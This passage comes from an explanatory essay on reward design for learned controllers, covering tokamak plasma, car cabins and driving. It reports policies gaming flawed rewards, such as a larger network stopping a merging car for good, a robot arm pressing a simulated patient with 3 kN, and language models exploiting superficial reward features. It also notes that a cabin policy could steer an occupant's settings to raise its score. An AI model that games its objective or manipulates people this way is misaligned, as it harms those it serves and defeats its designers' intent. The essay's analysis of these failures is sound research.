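| Default reward, trained for longer | 0.541 | 0.723 | 0.502 |
| Default reward, then strict on X-points | 0.289 | 0.845 | 0.717 |
| Strict on X-points from the start | 1.199 | 4.536 | 6.143 |

The strict reward produced the best X-points as a second stage of training, where it cut the error by 57% compared with the default. The extra training alone explains only about a third of that reduction. Using the strict reward from the start produced the worst X-points. It mostly failed because the learner usually put the second X-point in the wrong place and then received almost no signal about which way to move it. The results of those runs varied widely, so some of them probably found the right place partly by chance.

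Tightening the reward gradually gave an error of 0.490 cm on the simpler task, which did not significantly improve on the default. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the learner's estimates of future reward could not keep up with the changing reward.

The designer wanted accurate X-points in all of these runs, but getting them required knowing that this learner would struggle if it started with the strict reward. The objective had to suit the learner as well as the goal, and the paper acknowledges that designing rewards "is an art".

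### Changing the reward also changes the goal

Tracey and colleagues write that many choices of good and bad values should, in theory, be roughly equivalent, because a smaller error always scores at least as well as a larger one. They think the choice matters in practice because learners search imperfectly.

The strict and default rewards rank errors at any single moment in the same order, but they can rank policies differently because a policy's score is a sum over many moments. Suppose one policy holds a steady error of 1 cm and another alternates between 0 and 2.5 cm. The default reward gives the steady policy an average of 0.84 per step and the alternating one 0.71. The strict reward reverses the order, giving them 0.47 and 0.55. A designer who changes how strict the reward is to help the learner may therefore also change which behaviour is best.

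The way the scores combine matters too. TCV's policies have several aims, and the reward merges their scores $r_i$ with a function called SmoothMax:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i\, e^{\alpha r_i}}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{\alpha r_i}}$$

The $w_i$ are ordinary weights. If $\alpha$ is zero, the result is a weighted average, and the more negative $\alpha$ is, the closer the result comes to the lowest score. Two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.55 with $\alpha$ at 0, and 0.22 with $\alpha$ at −5.

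A strongly negative $\alpha$ makes it harder to sacrifice one aim for another. Tracey and colleagues warn that it also removes the incentive to improve the aims that are already going well. Such an improvement can even lower the combined score. In the example, raising the 0.9 to a perfect 1 lowers the combined score from 0.221 to 0.214, because the weaker score then counts for more. A designer who chose $\alpha$ for its general effect would probably not expect this.

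### Help from outside the reward

The plasma learner also needed changes unrelated to the reward. Its policy responds only to the latest measurements, so it can't detect that a small error has persisted for a long time. Hand-written controllers solve this with an integral term. Tracey and colleagues computed the average error in the plasma current so far and gave it to the policy as an extra input, which considerably reduced the lasting error.

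The engineers also had to help the learner practise. In one task, its score stayed near 80 out of 100 for days, until it learned to form an X-point at the required moment. Simulating one full experiment takes about five hours, so the learner had few chances to learn this. The engineers split the experiment into shorter pieces and let the learner start from any of them. Together with reusing existing policies for similar tasks, this cut training time by a factor of three or more.

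More recent work still relies on this kind of help. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to hold a plasma at the right height. On their machine, 38% of 251 recent experiments had ended in a sudden loss of the plasma, mostly because it had moved up or down. The policy took over in more than ten real experiments and kept the plasma stable. In seven representative experiments, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about the same as the existing hand-tuned controller's, and it drove the coils less hard. Xing and colleagues added an integral term too, this time outside the policy, to correct for differences between the simulator and the machine.

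These experiments show that a policy trained on a stated objective can control a real and very unstable system, and that skilled engineers used their knowledge of feedback to make it work.

Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, multiply the scores for two aims instead of averaging them. Their simulated policy controls the plasma's stored energy and its safety factor, a measure of how the magnetic field lines twist. Each score falls from 1 to 0.1 when the error reaches 200 megajoules in stored energy or 2.0 in the safety factor. An error of 100 megajoules is thus as serious as an error of 1.0 in the safety factor, and the choice of slopes sets the relative weight of the two aims.

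Multiplying the scores for the two aims makes the reward for improving one depend on how close the other is to its target. If the stored energy is exactly right, correcting a safety-factor error of 2.0 raises the reward by 0.9. If the stored energy is 200 megajoules off, the same correction raises it by only 0.09. This encourages the learner to achieve both aims together, but gives it little guidance while both are still far from their targets.

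Choi and colleagues also end the run with a reward of −1 when the simulation fails or the stored energy leaves its permitted range. All other steps score above zero, so a policy gains by keeping the run going. In the cabin study, every step scores zero or less. If a run stopped when a temperature left its permitted range, a policy could avoid further penalties by pushing the temperature out of range. Brusey and colleagues prevented this by continuing such a run at the worst possible penalty.

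### Guiding a learner without changing the goal

Tracey and colleagues call their changes to the reward "reward shaping". More often, the term means guiding learning with extra reward for something that doesn't matter in itself. In the cabin study, the learner received no credit for getting closer to comfort. A bonus of 1 point for each degree the cabin moves towards 24 °C would provide that credit, but it needs a matching penalty for moving away. Otherwise, a policy can collect the bonus for ever by repeatedly letting the cabin warm up and cooling it again.

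In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward, where $\gamma$ is the learner's own discount factor. Over a run of $T$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounted total of all the extra rewards comes to

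$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Over a long run, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't affect. Every policy that starts in the same state gets the same total extra reward, so the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best.

In a cabin, let the potential be minus the distance from 24 °C, with $\gamma$ at 0.99:

- Cooling from 34 to 33 °C and warming back to 34 °C earns 1.09 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.199.
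- Staying at 34 °C for the same two steps earns 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.199.

Going back and forth gains nothing, yet the learner gets an immediate reward for its first step in the right direction.

Chen's penalty for each degree away from 24 °C also guides the learner, but it does not have this form and it changes the objective. Because the penalty applies at every step, a cabin held at 23.1 °C scores worse than one held at 24 °C, although both count as comfortable under the original reward. A designer may well prefer the new objective.

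The guarantee covers only the best possible policy, so shaping may change the policy of a learner that stops short of it. If a run can end early, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't vanish, and the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end. The designer also has to know roughly which states lead to the goal. This is easy in the cabin, but in the snowflake task it would mean knowing which plasma shapes lead towards a second X-point.

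### How designers choose rewards in practice

Most research on learning methods uses benchmarks with ready-made rewards, as Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An engineer with a real machine has to write the reward, usually by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described their process also used trial and error.

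In 2025 Togashi reviewed the reward functions in 79 studies of heating and cooling. According to Liebeskind and colleagues, the review found 68 reward structures whose weights the researchers had chosen by trial. Zaregarizi and Yavari cite the same review as finding that most of these reward functions suit one problem and rarely transfer to other buildings or climates.

Engineers can reasonably tune a reward by trial and error, as they do hand-written controllers, but this means adjusting the reward until one particular learner behaves well. Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that a reward can become overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings. They also found signs of this overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards.

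For the Brussels house, Liebeskind and colleagues found that the same weight could lead to quite different energy use and comfort depending on the control method, especially at low weights. A designer who replaces the learner may therefore have to tune the reward again.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge how good each action is in each state separately. A learner adds up the rewards, so judgements that are sensible individually can together reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a designer might give 0 points for a hot cabin with the fan off, 0.5 for a hot cabin with the fan running and 1 for reaching comfort, which ends the run. Without discounting, a policy that runs the fan for 4 steps before reaching comfort earns 3 points, while one that stretches the cooling to 20 steps earns 11.

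A designer who tunes a reward this way has checked it only in the situations they tried. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a learner treat the written reward as evidence from those situations about what the designer wants, and avoid risks in unfamiliar ones.

### Whether the work has gone or moved

Learning a controller from an objective removes some of the design work. Nobody had to write a real-time shape estimator for the TCV policy or tune a separate loop for each controlled quantity. In the cabin study, nobody chose a fan speed for each combination of temperatures.

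Computers now do other work, such as choosing a learner's technical settings. Liebeskind and colleagues used automatic searches to choose theirs, running 3,584 trials in total, far more than an engineer would attempt by hand.

The designer still has to choose weights, reference values and training stages, watch what the policy does, and choose again. This resembles tuning a feedback loop, except that each attempt takes longer. An engineer can change a gain and see the effect at once, but a new reward requires training a new policy, which took 85 minutes in the cabin study and takes days or weeks for plasma.

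The effects of changing a reward are also harder to contain. An engineer can edit a fuzzy rule for defrosting and leave the other rules alone. When Tracey and colleagues made the reward stricter about X-points, the shape and current became slightly less accurate than with the same amount of extra training on the old reward. The differences were not statistically significant, but there is no guarantee that changing one part of a reward will leave the rest of the behavior unchanged.

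On the other hand, one weight can replace a decision that would otherwise affect many rules. An engineer would have needed far longer to write 16 rule sets than to produce the 16 cabin policies by changing the weight on energy. The claim that the designer only has to say what is wanted is therefore nearly true for easy tasks, where the learner finds some reward early and can build on it. For harder tasks, the designer also needs to understand how the learner searches. That skill is different from writing rules and may be needed just as often.

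### Rewards written by language models

Language models can do much of this tuning. Typically, the model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs. A learner trains a policy on each one. The system then picks the best policy and returns its results to the language model, which revises the reward and starts another round.

In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a language model wrote eight rewards for training a robot arm to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the best led to a policy that succeeded 89% of the time and the worst to one that never succeeded. A person who wrote a single plausible reward could have gotten either result.

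The paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs such methods under equal conditions on simulated robots. Six published methods performed similarly, though REvolve was the strongest on most tasks. The researchers tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and after the first round the language models mainly adjusted the coefficients. This was the same trial and error that the engineers in the surveys used, but faster and with more attempts. If each training took 85 minutes, as in the cabin study, the benchmark's full budget of 40 trainings would take about 57 hours on one processor.

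Someone still has to provide the score that decides which policy is best. Some methods use a score that comes with the benchmark, and others use a model that interprets images to rate pictures of the robot at work. In one study, two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained policies and rated how far each had completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked.

In walking and crawling tasks with a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. To test whether the learners were the cause, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the trained policies, so the problem was the benchmark's reward, which people had written.

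In another task, a robot arm scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the task's reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for what patients prefer, but the method did not use that reward to choose a policy.

There were only two raters, and both helped write the paper, but few people would dispute their verdict on these cases. They agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed its task (0.83). Their completion ratings matched the benchmark scores well for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but poorly for the assistive tasks (0.36) and the humanoid (0.26). Force is hard to see in a recording, so people and image models are likely to miss it.

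Most discomfort in a car is also invisible. A language model could easily write and tune a reward for cabin climate control, but if policies were ranked by the 2017 formula for equivalent temperature, the winner could still keep the air at 38 °C around cold seats. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that stronger methods will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

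There is little evidence so far from heating and cooling. Zaregarizi and Yavari warn that rewards written by language models are not guaranteed to meet comfort standards, and say their experiments demonstrate this. The warning is reasonable, but none of the rewards they tested came from a language model.

### Learning from the occupant's adjustments

A passenger who turns a dial also reveals something about what the objective should be. Petre built this into the cabin learner. The simulated occupant's three parts predicted whether the person would change a setting, which one, and to what value.

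The adjustments affect the reward in two ways. The comfort term becomes the distance between the current equivalent temperature and a target that Petre calculates from the occupant's settings. The same settings define a potential for reward shaping, which rises as the cabin's temperature, air speed and vent direction approach the chosen values. One version, called look-back advice, also depends on the fan speeds that the policy chooses. In training, it reached the target after an average of 496 one-second steps, compared with 505 for shaping by state alone.

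With shaping, Petre trained the policies for 75,000 episodes (2.9 simulated years according to the thesis, less than half the life of a car) instead of 200,000. Without shaping, a policy trained for 200,000 episodes on the occupant's own target took 14 minutes to cool a hot cabin to that target. But Petre also stopped discounting later rewards and added a large reward for reaching the target, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from shaping.

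The choice of learner also mattered here. Double Sarsa with look-back advice produced the best policy. All six variants of Expected Sarsa and its double version used an average of 20 W and kept the occupant comfortable only 8 to 9% of the time. Like Chen's two idle policies, they had learned to save energy by doing almost nothing.

The best learned policy held the desired temperature for 86% of the trip and used 1.07 kW, while a bang-bang controller that measured equivalent temperature held it for 73% and used 0.84 kW. The simulated occupant changed the settings 14.7 times per trip under the learned policy and 8.4 times under the bang-bang controller. If people mostly change the settings when they are uncomfortable, as Petre's first rule assumes, this counts against the learned policy. But the occupant model makes some changes at random, so a trial with real passengers would be needed to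 check this.

An occupant's adjustment can be hard to interpret. Petre computes the target from both the temperature and the fan speed that the occupant selects. By the 2017 formula, the target is 22 °C if the occupant sets 22 °C, the seats are at 22 °C and the air is still. If they turn up the fan until the air moves at 1 metre a second, the target falls to about 17.7 °C, but they may only have wanted the car to cool faster. Some drivers set the dial well past the temperature they want for the same reason.

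The target also depends on how the occupant reacts to the policy. A policy could raise its score by making the cabin comfortable, or by leading the occupant to choose a temperature that is easier to reach. A fixed target of 24 °C is cruder, but the policy can't influence it.

Adjustments also leave the designer with several decisions to make. They don't show how much range a driver would give up for one more degree of warmth, and Petre took the weight on energy from the cabin study. The thesis leaves fan noise and fogged windows to future work, and suggests treating fogging as a constraint. Noise preferences would be difficult to learn from adjustments, because a driver may turn the fan down to reduce either the noise or the draught.

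## Checking what an objective implies

A capable learner returns a policy with a high score, but the argument for learning holds only if that policy also controls the cabin well. A designer can test part of this premise before training, because the objective assigns a score to any trip, including a made-up one. If a bad trip scores higher than a good one, a learner that searches well will tend to find the bad one.

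### Eight checks for a reward

Knox, Allievi and colleagues based eight checks on this idea in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to 19 papers on learned driving. They examined ten of the papers closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 5 is flawed, while failing any of checks 6 to 8 is a reason to look further. The table applies all eight to the 2017 cabin reward.

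| Check | What to look for | The 2017 cabin reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of doing the task, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | None: it scores comfort and energy use |
| 2. Preference order | A trip that people agree is worse scores higher | 5 °C with the heater off beats 22 °C using 1 kW |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward favours a gamble that people would refuse | Any risk of fog is acceptable, because fog costs nothing |
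| 4. Loopholes | Trained policies do something undesirable that earns points | A strong draught makes 30 °C count as comfortable, as in Chen's tests |
| 5. Missing aims | A result that matters has no term | Clear glass and fresh air |
| 6. Redundant aims | Two terms measure the same result | None |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until one learner behaved well | No sign of it: the paper gives a reason for the weight |
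| 8. Incomplete description | The reward, discount factor, ending conditions or step length is missing | No step length, and the formula doesn't fit the reported rewards |

The cabin reward does better than most of the driving rewards on the first check. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward encouraged particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely had shaping of this kind, and none of the eight separated it from the real aim or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

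Each of the ten rewards lacked at least one aim from a list that includes fuel use, wear on the car and the passengers' experience. But adding the missing aims can count the same harm twice, as when separate penalties for collisions and repair costs both cover damage to the car. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that too many terms make a reward harder to tune and can give the learner conflicting signals.

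### Comparing a crash with a parked car

People find it hard to score trips consistently, but they can often say which of two trips is better. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone affected would choose the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough information for the calculation, and seven of them gave the crash a higher score. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where safety matters less.)

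One of these rewards, for driving through a roundabout, gives a car travelling at 18 km/h 5 points every tenth of a second and subtracts 0.1 for the time taken. The penalty for a crash is 10 points, plus 1 for leaving the lane, which is less than the car earns in a quarter of a second of driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* estimates that a complete trip of 125 metres earns 1,225 points, a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 601.5, and a parked car loses 50.

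Under the same reward, a stationary car loses 1 point a second, and a crash ends the run. If something blocks the road for good and more than about ten seconds remain, the car loses fewer points by hitting it than by waiting for the rest of the run.

Comparisons can also expose a problem with a term that looks harmless. An obvious way to reward progress is to score a car by the share of the route it completes. A car that always stops halfway then scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the second car, which in effect cancels half its trips. The BIRD researchers compared their two hand-written policies in the same way.

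### How much risk a reward accepts

Two of the nine driving rewards put the parked car above the crash. They still have to pass a harder test, because no real driver chooses between a certain crash and staying at home. The choice is between staying at home and a trip that will probably go well. For some crash risk $q$, the reward gives both options the same expected score:

$$q = \frac{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

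Each $G$ is the total reward for one kind of trip. This value of $q$ is the indifference point, the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score equally. Driving scores better at any lower risk, so $q$ is the highest crash risk that is acceptable under this reward.

| | Driving among pedestrians | Crossing an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Length of trip | 40 m | 20 m |
| Arrives | −31.4 | 0.8 |
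| Stays parked | −120 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | −2,342 | −10.1 |
| Accepted crash risk per trip | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Distance driven per crash | 1.02 km | 0.11 km |

(The appendix of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* prints −515.71 for the crash among pedestrians, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Its final result of 1.02 km fits the full penalty, which the table uses.)

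For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, an estimate of the effect of alcohol. A policy that crashed 2,000 times as often would still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine rewards, the one for driving among pedestrians.

The exact figures depend on the assumptions. The parked car in the pedestrian task scores −120 because it loses one point per second until the two-minute limit. With a four-minute limit, the accepted crash risk would rise from 3.8% to 9%. A simulator also records every collision, including the many minor ones that police never hear about. But no reasonable change to these assumptions would eliminate a 2,000-fold difference.

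To match the drunk teenager, the score for a crash among pedestrians would have to fall from about −2,300 to about −4.4 million. Many engineers would object that a learner with such a penalty would never drive. Because it crashes often early in training, it would correctly learn that staying parked scores best and stop gathering the experience it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or use shaping that is known to be safe. They point out that the largest penalty a learner can cope with depends on how well it currently drives. The true reward describes the task, so it shouldn't change as the learner improves. They suggest setting the true penalty first, then training with a smaller one and raising it in stages to the true value. The plasma experiments give this idea mixed support, since a stricter reward helped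 as a second stage of training but gradual tightening made no clear difference.

Newer papers on driving rewards report similar weaknesses. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that many rewards still give every collision the same hand-set penalty, so scraping a post at low speed is penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The penalty is also hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the size of all the other terms. Nine of the papers reviewed left out comfort. The review calls for a standard way to validate rewards, which suggests that the eight checks had not become routine. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that the safety terms in earlier rewards are too simple, and proposes one based on formal models of safe distance. Both papers criticise individual terms, so the crash rates from the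 2021 study remain the clearest figures on how much crash risk a whole reward permits.

### A fogged windscreen as a gamble

The same calculation works for a cabin. Suppose a policy can save 1 kW throughout a 500-step trip by letting in less fresh air, but this may fog the windscreen for 30 steps, or about a minute. The reward that Brusey and colleagues published has no term for fog, so the designer adds a penalty of 1 point per fogged step, the same as for discomfort.

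The saving is worth 500 × 1,000 / 30,000, or 16.7 points. Fogging costs 30 points. The two options score the same when the chance of fog is

$$q = \frac{16.7}{30} = 0.56$$

Cutting the fresh air therefore scores better whenever the chance of a fogged windscreen is below 56%. The 1-point penalty allows a risk that no driver would take, even though it looks strict beside the other terms in the original reward, where no penalty per step is larger than the one for discomfort.

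If the printed formula is right, reducing the accepted risk to 1 in 10,000 requires a penalty of about 5,600 points per fogged step. With the weights that fit the study's reported rewards, the saving would be worth about 340 points. It would then outweigh a penalty of 1 point even if fog were certain, and reducing the accepted risk to 1 in 10,000 would require a penalty of about 113,000.

These sums give every step equal weight, as Knox and colleagues do, because they treat discounting as an aid to learning and not as part of the task. But the 2017 learner maximises discounted reward, with a factor of 0.99 per step. Discounted to the start of the trip, the saving is worth 3.3 points. A minute of fog at the start loses 26 points, so the learner would accept a risk of up to 13%. Fog that begins more than about seven minutes into the trip loses fewer points than the saving gains, even when the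 fog is certain. A designer should do the calculation both with and without discounting, to compare what the learner will pursue with what the designer asked for.

### When a penalty is enough

Despite the figure of 5,600, a sensible weight can protect a driver's view in some cases. In the earlier example of a sealed cabin at 0 °C, the windscreen fogs after about six minutes and stays fogged, which leaves about 325 fogged steps in a 17-minute trip. Preventing them takes 490 W of heat, or 8 points. Even a penalty of 1 point per fogged step is enough to justify the heating, because the fog is certain and lasts a long time.

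*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large a penalty has to be in cases like this. Suppose a bad action leads to an unsafe state within $H$ steps, and the run then stays there and loses $C$ points per step. If the ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, a safe action always scores higher when

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

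The 2017 reward lies between roughly −1.25 and 0. If fog follows within 180 steps, or six minutes, a penalty of about 8 points per step is enough. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, under its conditions, some finite penalty is always sufficient and a larger one does not harm the best policy. It adds that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. *ROSARL* (2023) notes that too large a penalty may slow learning, so it looks for the smallest one that works.

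The bound of 8 points holds only if some action is certain to stay safe. A car has no such action, because wet coats, a faulty humidity sensor or a sudden drop in temperature can fog the glass under almost any policy. The learner therefore compares one small risk with another, and the penalty determines how many points it will give up to reduce the risk of fogging.

A penalty this large is hard to learn from when fogging is rare. At 5,600 points per step, one fogged minute adds a penalty of about 167,000 points. If that happens in 1 run in 10,000, the average penalty is 16.7 points per run, but the total varies by about 1,700 points from run to run (one standard deviation). Estimating the average to within 1 point would take nearly three million runs, and the cabin study used 200,000. With too few runs, what the learner learned about ventilation would depend largely on how many of those runs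 happened to include fogging.

The accepted risk also rises in colder weather. At −10 °C, cutting the same amount of fresh air saves about 40% more heat than at 0 °C. With a fixed penalty, the policy therefore accepts about a 40% higher chance of fog on days when the glass is colder and fogs more easily.

Knox and colleagues suggest a more principled way to set such weights, by expressing every aim in money. American agencies already do this for deaths. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one at \$11.6 million. If a minute behind fogged glass carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, that minute costs \$11.60 in expectation. Saving 1 kW for 17 minutes is worth about 6 cents if electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the accepted chance of fog is about 0.5%. People could dispute the one-in-a-million figure, but accident research can investigate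 it, unlike a penalty of 5,600 points.

A minimum flow of fresh air avoids these problems for the windscreen. The calculation is most useful for risks that a fixed limit can't remove, and for exposing a safety term that is too small to matter.

### Measuring agreement with people's choices

Each of these comparisons has a yes-or-no result. A designer adjusting several weights also needs to know whether a change has brought the reward closer to what people want. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Someone who knows the task says which trip is better in each of a number of pairs, and the coefficient measures how often the reward agrees:

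$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X$ is the number of pairs that only the reward scores as equal, and $Y$ the number that only the person does. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Their example is a car that scores 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A risky car that arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected score of 4. The reward ranks it above the parked car, while a person would probably prefer the parked one. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

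An objective that omits an aim gives the same score to outcomes that differ only in how well they meet that aim. Suppose the cabin uses the same power on three trips: one comfortable with clear glass, one comfortable with fogged glass, and one chilly with clear glass. A driver would probably rank the fogged trip last. The 2017 reward gives both comfortable trips the same score and ranks the chilly one last. Comparing the trips in pairs gives one agreement, one disagreement and one tie, so the coefficient is 0.

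Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, provided the trips in each pair start from the same range of conditions. Neither change affects which policy is best. But the coefficient weights every pair equally, so an error about a crash affects the coefficient no more than an error about a slightly late arrival.

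A coefficient of 1 shows only that the objective agrees with the person on the pairs they judged. If the crash penalty in the driving example is 91 points instead of 50, the risky car scores −0.1, the order matches the person's, and the coefficient rises to 1. A car that crashes on 5% of its trips would still score 4.95, well above the parked car, but the person wasn't asked about that car, so the coefficient doesn't reflect whether they would agree.

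In the 2025 study, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for a simple grid game. They picked the reward that trained better policies in 93% of choices when they could see the coefficient and 65% when they couldn't. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of landings, and each participant saw 15 of those pairs. All the participants saw the scores their weights gave to both landings in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient after every change.

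The researchers then trained policies on each person's final reward. Policies from the group with the coefficient touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. With five people and an average of 20%, a standard error that large means that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward in that group had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

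Participants reported about 30% less mental workload with the coefficient, but they still changed their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues responded by having a program learn the reward directly from the comparisons. Someone still has to supply those comparisons, and the study shows how hard it is for experienced people to predict the effect of eight numbers, even when they can see the scores of 15 pairs.

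### Flaws that a weak learner does not find

Training a policy and watching it, without first checking the objective, catches many mistakes, but a policy can behave well under a flawed reward because it has not learned to exploit the flaw. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by writing nine flawed rewards for simulated traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game. They trained policies of different sizes on each reward and scored them on the aim that the reward was supposed to represent.

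In five of the nine cases, more capable learners did worse on the real aim. In four of those, the decline came suddenly as the policy's neural network grew. One case involved cars merging onto a motorway. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward increased with average speed. Small networks slowed the traffic a little to let the car on the slip road join. Larger ones stopped that car permanently, which kept the other cars moving.

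Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres a second and would slow to 28 to let a waiting car join. If the waiting car joins, all 21 cars average 28 metres a second. If it stands still for ever, they average 28.6. A designer who compared these two outcomes would have found the flaw quickly, but watching the small networks would not have revealed it.

Pan and colleagues also made learners more capable without making them larger. In the video game, longer training first raised the score on the real aim and then lowered it. In the traffic test, finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the score on the real aim, while the reward stayed about the same. The reward and the real aim were positively correlated in most of their tests, including some where learners exploited the difference between them.

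Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm, so a flaw doesn't always matter. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also notes that exploiting a reward has typically produced unintended but benign behaviour, and lists several proposals for limiting how hard a system optimises a doubtful objective. Applying these in a car cabin would mean accepting a less capable learner and losing some of the benefit of learning.

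*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models. Early in training, a high reward goes with real quality, but further optimisation leads to unfamiliar outputs, where the reward responds to superficial features instead. The 2017 cabin policy could barely heat a cold car, so it may have been too weak to exploit the comfort formula by overheating the air around cold seats. If an engineer kept the same reward but used a more capable learner, the score could improve while the cabin became less comfortable.

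### Comparisons that nobody makes

All of these checks depend on the situations people choose to examine. Muslimani and colleagues warn that checking a reward only on trips from a narrow range of conditions can miss its faults in other conditions, and they recommend a varied set. In their game on a four-by-four grid, the coefficient from 12 well-chosen examples closely tracked the one from 1,200. A car meets many more kinds of situation, so 12 trips would probably be too few.

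A larger sample doesn't fully solve the problem, because training changes which situations occur. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves this for a broad class of tests that score a reward on a fixed sample, including tests of how often it ranks pairs correctly. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward, true aim and sample, so every such test gives identical results in all four. The cases differ only in the policy from which training starts, yet optimising the reward helps in some and does harm in others. The result concerns rewards for language models, but the reasoning also applies to a coefficient calculated from a fixed set of cabin trips.

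A program can help look for the missing situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) builds on the idea that a written reward is evidence about what the designer wants. The program keeps other reward weights that fit that evidence about as well. It then searches a large set of possible situations for one that best distinguishes between the weights, and shows it to the designer, who revises the reward. In a simplified driving task, this method improved behaviour in new situations faster than ordinary revision did, and it tended to find cases where the current reward failed.

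The search covers only situations that the simulator can represent. He and Dragan say their method works best when those situations include everything the machine will meet in use, and that otherwise it can still fail in ways nobody anticipated. The 2017 cabin simulator doesn't model humidity, so a program could try every combination of temperatures without ever proposing a trip on which the windscreen fogs.

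## Checking a trained controller when there are no rules to read

### What an engineer can do with a rule table

The fuzzy controller in the cabin study has nine entries. One sets the air to hot and the fan to medium speed when the cabin air is cold and the seats are hot. An engineer can read that entry, doubt it and change the fan speed to low. The other eight entries stay the same, so the car behaves differently only where the edited entry applies.

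The learned policy for the same car can't be edited this way. To choose a setting, it compares 60 estimates, each the sum of 30 stored numbers, so explaining one decision can involve up to 1,800 numbers. Most of these also affect decisions in neighbouring states. The neural network that Ziadi and colleagues trained for eight zones has 84 inputs, 16 outputs and about 29,500 adjustable numbers. No single adjustable number stands for a decision such as "low fan in a warm cabin". To correct one behaviour, an engineer has to change the objective, train again and find out what else has changed.

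Rules are easy to read only one at a time, though. In the Ford example, a sensible rule and a sensible formula combined to blow cold air onto the driver's feet. *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Policy Represented by Fuzzy Rules* (Ishihara and Igarashi, 2020) gives a larger example. It describes a controller that keeps a simulated car at a set distance behind another, using 20 fuzzy rules such as "if the gap is long and the car is slow, accelerate strongly". All the rules that apply to some degree influence the pedals at once, each in proportion to its weight.

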